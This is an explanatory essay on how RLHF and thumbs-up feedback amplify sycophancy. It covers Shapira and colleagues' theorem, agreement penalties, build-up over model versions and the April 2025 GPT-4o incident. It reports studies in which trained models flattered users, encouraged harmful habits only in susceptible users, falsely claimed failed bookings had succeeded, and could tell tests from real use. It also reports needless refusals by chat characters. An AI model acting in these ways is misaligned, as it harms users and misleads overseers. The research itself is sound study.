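A modest preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the formula behind DPO, in which the trained model's probability of a reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(*k* × *r*) / *Z*. Here *r* is the reply's reward, *Z* is the average of e^(*k* × *r*) over the starting model's replies, and *k* is 1/β. A larger *k* means a weaker KL penalty and therefore stronger optimisation.

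Now take a prompt in which the user has expressed a false belief. Let *A* be 1 for a reply that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The theorem states that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(*k* × *r*)) / *Z*

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training increases agreement exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(*k* × *r*) than the others. If *a* is the share of the starting model's replies that agree, *m*₁ is that average for the agreeing replies and *m*₀ is the average for the rest, then

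change = *a* × (1 − *a*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

Suppose 30% of the starting model's replies confirm the tenant's mistaken belief that a week's notice is enough, and the other 70% correct it. Each confirmation scores 1.0, each correction scores 0.5, and *k* is 2. Then *m*₁ is e², or 7.39, and *m*₀ is e, or 2.72. *Z* is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72, or 4.12. The share of replies that confirm the mistake rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 4.67 / 4.12, or 0.24, so it reaches 54% after one round of training.

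When optimisation is weak, the exponentials hardly matter and only the average scores count:

change ≈ *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

In the example, this gives a rise of 21 points, close to the exact 24.

The factor *a* × (1 − *a*) is nearly zero when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. Training therefore barely changes the answers of a model that almost always gets the notice period right. The next table applies the same scores to different starting rates and adds a much stronger optimisation for comparison.

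| Replies that agree at the start | After training, *k* = 2 | After training, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

Shapira and colleagues write that a confident starting model effectively eliminates the amplification. The last column shows that this holds only while optimisation is moderate. But the formula describes an ideal end point, which a real training run may never reach because the model may seldom produce, and so seldom be rewarded for, a reply with a probability of one in a thousand.

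Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak training increases agreement. At *k* = 2, the few high-scoring corrections get most of the weight, and agreement falls from 30% to 7%. The reverse can happen if most corrections score higher than most agreeing replies, but a few agreeing replies are charming enough to score far higher still. A company that checks only the average scores will then expect sycophancy to fall when it is about to rise.

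The theorem applies to any behaviour that correlates with high reward, including the farewells that Meta's assistant learned from love reactions. A similar result holds when a company picks the best of several replies, except that each reply's rank replaces its exponentiated score.

### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Neither formula explains why an agreeing reply would score higher. With a reward model trained on pairs, whether agreement scores higher depends on how people choose between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Other pairs reveal little about this, because both replies take the same side.

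The Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model so that the difference between two replies' scores matches the log-odds that people prefer the first, which is the logarithm of the probability that they prefer the first divided by the probability that they prefer the second. Shapira and colleagues define a rater-bias statistic as the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing reply and a correcting one. With unlimited data and a reward model that can fit people's choices exactly, this statistic equals the gap in average scores between agreeing and correcting replies. The gap of 0.5 in the example would arise if raters chose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. This is close to the 59% in Chatbot Arena, although the Arena figure includes many cases where the user was right.

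Weak training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing replies with a correction. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so obviously wrong that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (−0.09) because the strong rejection of the tenth reply outweighs the mild preference for the others. Training can then favour subtler flattery, since the reward model still scores the other nine replies higher than the correction.

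This bias rewards agreement with whatever the user appears to believe, whichever side of a debate that is. A company therefore can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of prompts from people with opposing views.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. If the tenant believes in the one-week notice period, a reply that confirms it looks correct as well as pleasant. An independent annotator may not share the mistake. If the conjecture is right, thumbs data would be more likely than annotators' choices to reward sycophancy. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test it. A proper test would have users and annotators rate the same replies.

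### Testing the prediction

The same paper's experiments used factual prompts in which the user either gave a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, the team generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all of them with three public reward models trained on human choices.

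The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so training on these rewards would not increase agreement everywhere.

The team then had a separate model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

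One weakness is that the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers. Replies written to support the user may have sounded more encouraging or confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. The reward models were also scoring replies to someone else's false beliefs about quiz questions, and none had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from an assistant's users.

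### An agreement penalty

If the reward favours agreement, a company can subtract something from the score of each reply that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues show that the penalty needed to stop training from increasing agreement is

(1/*k*) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

whenever this is positive. In the tenant's case it is 0.5. Agreeing replies then score 0.5, the same as corrections, and the rate of agreement stays at 30%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least. It leaves the ranking within each group alone, so training can still make corrections clearer or more polite.

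The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that was there at the start, so three in ten replies would still mislead the tenant. A penalty of about 1.2 would reduce that to roughly one in ten. Calculating the exact penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper offers a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version prevents sycophancy from increasing on average, but not necessarily on each prompt.

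To apply the penalty, the company needs to know whether a reply agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Software can estimate whether a reply agrees, but agreement is often implicit. A reply that just helps the tenant write a one-week notice letter endorses the mistake without mentioning it. Training could also produce replies that please the user without the software detecting agreement, another form of reward hacking.

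Knowing whether the user is wrong is harder still. The penalty is meant to be zero when the user is right, but a company that can't tell may apply it anyway. Suppose another tenant correctly states the notice period, 90% of the starting model's replies agree, and the scores are the same as before. Ordinary training would raise correct agreement to 96%, while the misplaced penalty would hold it at 90%. If agreeing replies had outscored other replies by less than 0.5, correct agreement would fall. A quarrel between friends may have no correct answer to check against, and the Chatbot Arena votes looked worst in such cases.

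Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score made the chosen replies less sycophantic, but it is still unclear how much of the benefit of ordinary feedback survives.

The paper also suggests relying less on human raters and using written rules or AI judges instead, but these can bring in the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The team trained some copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed the instructions for one of 20 such values, and other copies with instructions for that value's opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts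 and the second with 36.9%, a gap of 3 points, compared with 0.3 after ten steps. The researchers had picked values likely to show an effect. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

### Learning which users to please

A model can learn to treat users differently, a more serious problem that averages over all users can hide. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO, the method for single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the latest version replied to new simulated users, another language model predicted how those users would rate the replies, and the researchers trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

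The team tried four settings and at first assumed that all users would reward harmful behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft in users who wanted support for it, and to agree with extreme political views. It also learned to play down the risks when a user was considering something harmful. In the fourth setting, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed with an error the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

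In the therapy-style setting, the researchers then had most users rate good advice highly, while a susceptible minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and give them harmful encouragement, while it behaved well with everyone else. In one pair of examples, the two users differed only in a description of their character. The result held even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

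The theorem helps explain why so few users were enough. Its condition applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes any information the model has about the user. If the model can tell the two groups apart, good ratings from the other 98% do little to protect the 2%.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed public safety data into training, but even when it made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. The model's scores on standard safety tests did improve, so it would have looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

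Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage, even when every user in training was susceptible. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Tests that include no susceptible users can't detect behaviour that the model shows only to them.

Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge a reply. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who chats with the model directly and, like a user, reveals something about themselves.

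The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and designed the susceptible ones to reward harmful behavior. The study therefore shows how training on such ratings can affect a model, but it doesn't measure how often real users give them.

A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that the result depends heavily on the model and the setting. The study trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of three of the settings, with half the users susceptible. In the therapy setting, larger models were less likely to single out susceptible users for harmful replies (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). When users asked a general assistant for advice or discussed politics, larger models were more likely to do so (0.81 and 0.72). Further tests traced the difference to features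 such as the therapist's role and whether the model had to infer susceptibility from the user's writing. Most existing safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful.

How each study chose its training examples also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations out of 160 in each round, so one rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already showed fairly often. They found that this on-policy training preserved some of the model's earlier safety training, while off-policy training bypassed it. This is another reason to be cautious with logged feedback, since an older model's replies may include highly rated flattery that the new model would almost never have produced itself.

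Released models already tend to agree more when they have information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Without information about the user, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the message's fictional author just before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Assistants that remember their users routinely have such information when they reply. The experiment doesn't show whether training on approval caused the effect.

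## How user-pleasing behaviour can build up over successive versions

In the example above, one round of training on approval raised agreement with the tenant's mistake from 30% to 54%. Companies release many versions, and users' reactions to each one help to train the next. Whether the bias keeps growing depends on what carries over from one version to the next, which may be the model's parameters (weights) or only the data it helped to produce.

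### When each version starts from the last

Suppose the company trains the next version from the one that agrees 54% of the time, and agreeing replies still score 0.5 more than corrections. Under the formula Shapira and colleagues use, each round of training at the same strength (*k* = 2) multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72.

| Version | Starting from the last version | Restarting from the original model |
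|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 54% |

The rises in the middle column get smaller because few corrections remain to be replaced. When a behaviour starts out rare, the rises get bigger at first. If the original model agreed in only 1% of its replies, the next five versions would agree in 3%, 7%, 17%, 36% and 60% of theirs. A company might well ignore the first rise, from 1% to 3%.

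A KL penalty doesn't prevent this build-up if the company measures it from the latest version. In the table's middle column, version 3 is at a KL distance of 0.78 from the original, although the three rounds that produced it covered distances of only 0.12, 0.11 and 0.06, which add up to 0.29. The shrinking distances make the model seem to be settling down. Three rounds at *k* = 2 produce the same model as one round at *k* = 6, where the penalty is only a third as strong.

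*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a simpler kind of training. Some image generators offer several pictures for each request, and the user picks one. If each new model learns to imitate the picks, and users choose from a very large number of candidates, *t* rounds have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/*t*. Without other data, the model ends up producing only the outputs that users like most. Choosing from just four candidates slows this down, because an output can become at most four times as common in each round. These increases compound, so something that appears in one output per thousand could appear in up to 64 per thousand after three rounds.

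Restarting every version from the same base model prevents it from inheriting user-pleasing behaviour through the previous version's weights. It was also the most reliable choice in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues. Models that continued from the previous round moved further from the original model each time, and in one comparison their average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. As a compromise, the researchers also started some models partway between the previous round's starting and final models. These improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. The judge scored general quality, so the experiment didn't measure changes in sycophancy.

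Cursor's live training continued from the version that people were using, while Meta rebuilt its chat characters from Llama 3.1 each time. But each new Meta model learned to imitate high-scoring replies from a pool of Meta's own chat models. If those replies were flattering, the new model would learn to flatter even without inheriting an earlier version's weights.

### What the data carry forward

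One way this behaviour can build up is through a new model copying the style of old replies in stored conversations. Nie and colleagues came across this when they tried to reduce emojis in Meta's character chats. They removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't raise the score. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The team concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the emoji use in the conversation histories.

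That is plausible, but removing the emojis doesn't remove everything that goes with them. If the reward model preferred excited sentences, training would have made the replies more excited, and emojis may have increased as a result. A second run on conversations without emojis could have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. Meta now also cleans up the conversations. It used a program to remove overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement learning prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

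Flattery could spread in the same way. If an old assistant praised every question before answering it, the next model could learn to do so too by being trained on its stored conversations.

The mix of people who give feedback may also change. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom half like to be agreed with and half want to be corrected. A more agreeable version drives away 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. People who like agreement now make up 56% of the users, and after two more such versions they make up 68%. Ratings would increasingly favour agreement, even though no user had changed their mind. An A/B test would count the users who left while it was running, but not those who had left earlier. New users would slow the shift. Companies have published too little about which users leave to show whether this shift happens.

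Finally, if an assistant nearly always agrees, users may get used to it and start to find corrections rude, which would widen the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting. Suppose the gap rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 over three rounds. If each version is trained from the previous one, the rate of agreement would be 54%, then 79%, then 94%. Even if each version is trained from the original model, the rate would rise from 54% to 59% and then 63%.

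*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility mathematically. It assumes that users pick their favourite outputs, the next version learns from those picks, and users' tastes then move part of the way towards what that version typically produces. If the picks are the only training data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the AI model and users' tastes eventually crowds out all the others, so the result depends on the starting point. If the company mixes in enough data from a fixed outside source, the process reaches the same end point from any start.

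"Enough" could be a lot, because the bounds in the proof seem to guarantee this only when users' picks make up less than a sixth of the training data, though a larger share might be safe in practice. The researchers tested their theory with small image generators and GPT-2, an early language model, so it is unclear how quickly real users' tastes change. Those tastes could also change in the other direction if people tire of praise.

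### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of models that change the data they are later trained on. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on the results, uses the new model and repeats the process. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model.

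Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Let *c* be the minimum curvature of the training loss, which measures how strongly the loss favours a single best model. Let *L* be the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Retraining is certain to settle if

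*s* < *c* / *L*

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most *s* × *L* / *c*. If this factor is 0.5, at most about 3% of the distance is left after five rounds, but if it is 0.9, up to 59% may be left. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a high forecast makes the outcome low and a low forecast makes it high, so each retrained model reverses the previous model's forecast.

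This guarantee doesn't cover language models, whose training loss lacks the required curvature. The theory is still useful for thinking about them because it separates whether a loop settles from whether it settles on a good model. For example, an assistant that flatters people who have come to expect flattery could be stable, since their ratings would give the company no reason to change it.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let people's response depend on their current state as well as on the latest model. This suits users whose expectations change slowly. Retraining can still converge under suitable conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability result that holds no matter how the model affects the data.

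Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can settle even when a model strongly influences its own data. One example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with high predictions more prominence. In each round,

new prediction = (*g* + *b* × old prediction) / (1 + *m*)

where *g* is the part of watch time that depends on the video's own quality, *b* is the strength of the feedback and *m* is a penalty on large predictions. With *g* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and no penalty, the prediction approaches 2, so feedback doubles the effect of quality and then stops. With *b* = 1.1 it would grow forever, but a penalty of 0.5 makes it settle at 2.5. If *b* is the same for every video, all the predictions grow by the same factor, and the best videos still rank highest.

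This is encouraging, but the ranking can fail when feedback is stronger for some things than for others. In Hardt's equations, without a penalty, a video with a quality of 1 and feedback of 0.8 settles at 5, while a better one with a quality of 1.2 and feedback of 0.5 settles at only 2.4. Similarly, an assistant's flattery might get stronger feedback than its accuracy. Retraining also recovers whatever part of people's reactions doesn't depend on the model, so if people have always liked being agreed with, it recovers that preference too.

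Hardt also considers language models trained on their own output. If 10% of each round's data is fresh and of high quality, the difference between the model and that fresh data shrinks by a tenth each round, so 35% of the difference remains after ten rounds. In this example, nobody chooses which of the model's replies to keep, so users' approval has no effect. Ferbach and colleagues included users' choices and found that mixing real data into every round limits how far the model can drift, although it still moves towards what users pick. Meta did something similar by including Llama 3.1's original fine-tuning data each time it built a new version of its characters, mainly to preserve the model's general skills.

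### Recommender systems and the lock-in hypothesis

Recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for each user, learn from clicks that depend on what the systems showed before. Researchers have long asked whether this traps people in echo chambers, where they see only views they already agree with. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, as well as studies that found the opposite. Systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion.

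These results about recommenders apply only partly to language models. A recommender can give each user a different selection, while companies have mostly trained language models on the combined preferences of all their users. Any narrowing would therefore affect everyone instead of dividing people into groups. An assistant that remembers its user is more like a recommender, but it can also write exactly the reply that the user would like to read, whereas a recommender has to choose from what already exists.

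Qiu and colleagues propose that AI assistants could make whole populations settle on false beliefs. In their mathematical model, an AI learns from its users' opinions and repeats the combined view to them. The users treat this as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. Let *n* be the number of users, *x* the weight that the AI gives to each user's opinion and *y* the weight that each user gives to the AI's. If *n* × *x* × *y* is greater than 1, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer, even though everyone keeps collecting their own evidence. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Very large groups don't automatically meet the condition, because each person's opinion usually counts for less in them.

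The researchers also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority that summarised their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, since the same language model played everyone.

The study also used real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat to measure how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. On the main measure, variety turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer GPT version. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Over the longer term, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

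Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The drops might reflect new abilities or a change in who was using the site. Even if the updates caused them, a narrower range of topics doesn't show more agreement, and nothing in the data links the change to training on users' approval. The study gives some reason to think that a new version can change what people write, which is one part of the loop.

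### Meta's corrections and its more positive tone

The best evidence that companies can stop a build-up comes from Meta's chat characters. Nie and colleagues tracked 12 features of the characters' replies over 15 versions and describe the process as self-correcting. The rate of needless refusals on internal test conversations rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% by version 15. On users' conversations, it fell from over 20% to under 5%. The share of replies with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12. After version 12's disappointing A/B test, the team changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emojis became less common.

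So a bad habit doesn't have to grow with every version. In the tenant example, a penalty that made agreeing replies score 0.5 less than corrections would reverse the table, taking agreement from 90% back to 76%, 54% and 30%. Retraining alone didn't correct Meta's model, though, and the correction people made was incomplete. In the paper's chart, the share of replies with emojis is more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1.

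Over the same 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues list both changes as improvements. They may be right, because people who chat with a character for fun have good reason to prefer a cheerful one that doesn't lecture them. But a model that was becoming more sycophantic would probably show the same two trends. The main features the team tracked didn't include whether characters agreed with users who were wrong, so the figures can't show whether sycophancy increased.

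The rise could have come from the data, the reward models or deliberate changes to the training. It can't simply have been inherited through the weights, because Meta restarted from Llama 3.1 each time. The first seven versions also preceded the public launch, when feedback came mainly from annotators and internal testers.

### The missing experiment

No public experiment appears to have isolated how sycophancy builds up over successive released versions. Wolf and colleagues separated the effect of starting weights, but they used simulated judgements and measured general quality rather than sycophancy. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn harmful flattery within a few rounds, but they used new simulated users each time, so users' expectations could not change.

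A proper test would train several series of models from the same base. In some series, each version would start from the previous one, while in others each would start again from the base. Some series would use new feedback for every version, and others would reuse the feedback given to the first. The company would randomly assign users to each series, keep them there for months, and test every version on the same questions from people with mistaken beliefs. If agreement with those beliefs rose only in the series where each version started from the previous one, inherited weights would be responsible. If it also rose in the restarted series, but only with new feedback, the new feedback would be the cause. Only a company with a popular assistant could easily run this test, and it would have to keep giving some users a version it suspected of misleading them.

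## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the release checks that followed

Sycophancy can also rise sharply in a single update. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

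### What had changed

OpenAI first wrote briefly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, then gave a fuller account on May 2. The company usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

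OpenAI has not explained how it turned clicks into a reward. Reinforcement learning requires scores for new replies that no user has rated, so the company almost certainly trained a model to predict the clicks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also thought user feedback probably reached GPT-4o indirectly.

OpenAI was certain that the update had made the model more sycophantic, but it called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It believed that the changes together, rather than the thumbs data alone, had weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

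Several changes can do damage in combination even if each is harmless alone. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 1 point higher, and a third reward scores them equally. OpenAI has not published its weights, so the weights below are invented.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs reward | Weight on third reward | Honest reply's lead |
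|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | +0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | +0.12 |
| 65% | 0% | 35% | +0.26 |
| 45% | 20% | 35% | −0.02 |

With only one of the new rewards, the honest reply still scores higher than the flattering one, but with both, training favours flattery. Removing either reward would fix the problem, so neither can be singled out as the cause. OpenAI could have measured each change's contribution by retraining the model without it, but it has published no such comparison.

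### Why the tests didn't stop it

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the ones used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

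The A/B test results were also good, almost inevitably, because the test measured how users reacted and training had just rewarded the model for pleasing them. A rise in approval could mean that the model had become more helpful or more flattering, and the test could not show which. A larger trial would have measured the same approval more precisely. The tenant who clicks thumbs-up on "yes, a week's notice is enough" counts as a satisfied user until the landlord objects, probably long after the test has ended.

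OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each candidate before release. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but this testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

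The testers' complaint was vague, but because it didn't depend on users' clicks, it was more informative than another favourable measure of approval would have been.

User feedback helped to expose the problem after the launch, though OpenAI doesn't specify which feedback it means. Being able to compare conversations in public probably helped, since someone chatting alone may not realise that the assistant praises everybody.

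### Should thumbs be a reward at all?

Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who had since left OpenAI, responded that including any thumbs-up data was risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected both training on thumbs ratings and relying on A/B tests to produce sycophancy. He wanted OpenAI to promise to use the ratings only to assess models, never as a reward, and noted that its account contained no such promise.

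Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, made the best case against training on user feedback. He argued that any reward has flaws a model can learn to exploit. A model rewarded for users' reactions learns to manipulate people, just as one rewarded for solving maths problems learns to cheat at maths. The experiments with simulated users support this concern, since a model learned to pick out the 2% who would reward harmful encouragement.

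OpenAI says that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that the company is responsible for interpreting them correctly. Users notice failures that nobody else can see. For example, only the tenant who asked for a lease summary knows whether it answered their question. Leaving these ratings out of training wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement, because paid annotators share it to some extent.

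Lowe objected to thumbs-up ratings, which flattering replies can earn, while OpenAI's example was a thumbs-down, so the two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of feedback. But a thumbs-down can also mislead, since a tenant who dislikes being corrected may give one to an accurate reply.

A company can avoid this by using complaints to find possible failures and then checking the facts separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a report on a model's safety and testing, published at its release), describes one such test. A grading model with web access checks the new model's claims in conversations where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. If a user has flagged a true statement by mistake, the test wastes a little effort but doesn't teach the model that the statement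 is false.

Mowshowitz's proposal would reduce the pressure towards flattery without removing it. A company that releases the best-liked of four candidates is still selecting for what users like, though much more weakly than thousands of training steps would. In April 2025, user approval affected both the training and the decision to launch, so changing only the reward would still have let approval influence the launch decision.

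### Blocking a launch over behaviour

After the incident, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, which gives people more time to notice problems. But volunteers are probably keener on the product than most users and may be less bothered by flattery.

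The August 2026 update to ChatGPT shows that these decisions are still hard. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad replies. The next table gives the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
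| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

Only the rise for self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three topics in its online trial, so it released the model and promised to investigate why the results disagreed. This was more defensible than the 2025 decision because the online trial measured undesirable replies instead of approval. But undesirable replies on these topics are rare in ordinary use, so a small trial could easily miss an increase.

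OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) described alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced the tests because of the model's ability to hack and to act on its own, so they are weak evidence of how the company would weigh a rise in flattery.

A blocking rule works only if someone has measured or noticed the problem. Meta's 65% ceiling on reward-model win rates is cruder, but it can signal a problem before anyone knows what it is. A blocking rule, like Cursor's automated tests, can also miss a slow rise in flattery if the company compares each version only with the last.

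### Testing for sycophancy

After the incident, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, and it also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company used conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward in training. The card also says that a system prompt is easy to change but affects replies less than training does.

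The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of messages chosen because they could prompt a bad reply. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

For the A/B figures, OpenAI checked a random sample of replies for sycophancy, the kind of measurement it lacked in April. However, the card gives only the relative change. A 69% fall would leave about 1.6% of replies sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate had been 5%, but about 0.16% if it had been 0.5%.

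Using a sycophancy score as a reward also makes it less reliable as a test. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are sycophantic and the grader recognises four-fifths of them. If training eliminates every kind of sycophantic reply the grader recognises, the measured rate falls from 8% to zero, but 2% of replies are still sycophantic. The proposed agreement penalty has the same weakness. The system card doesn't specify whether OpenAI used a different grader for the final tests.

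A model can also become too critical. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company that tracked only sycophancy would have missed this increase.

The same card gives reason to doubt test results in general. Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and its internal activity suggested that it could largely tell tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. If a model flatters users less when it detects a test, its score will understate how much it flatters them in real use.

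### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI now also tests candidate models on conversations that users have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Software takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a user's message. The candidate writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurately the test predicted the model's behaviour.

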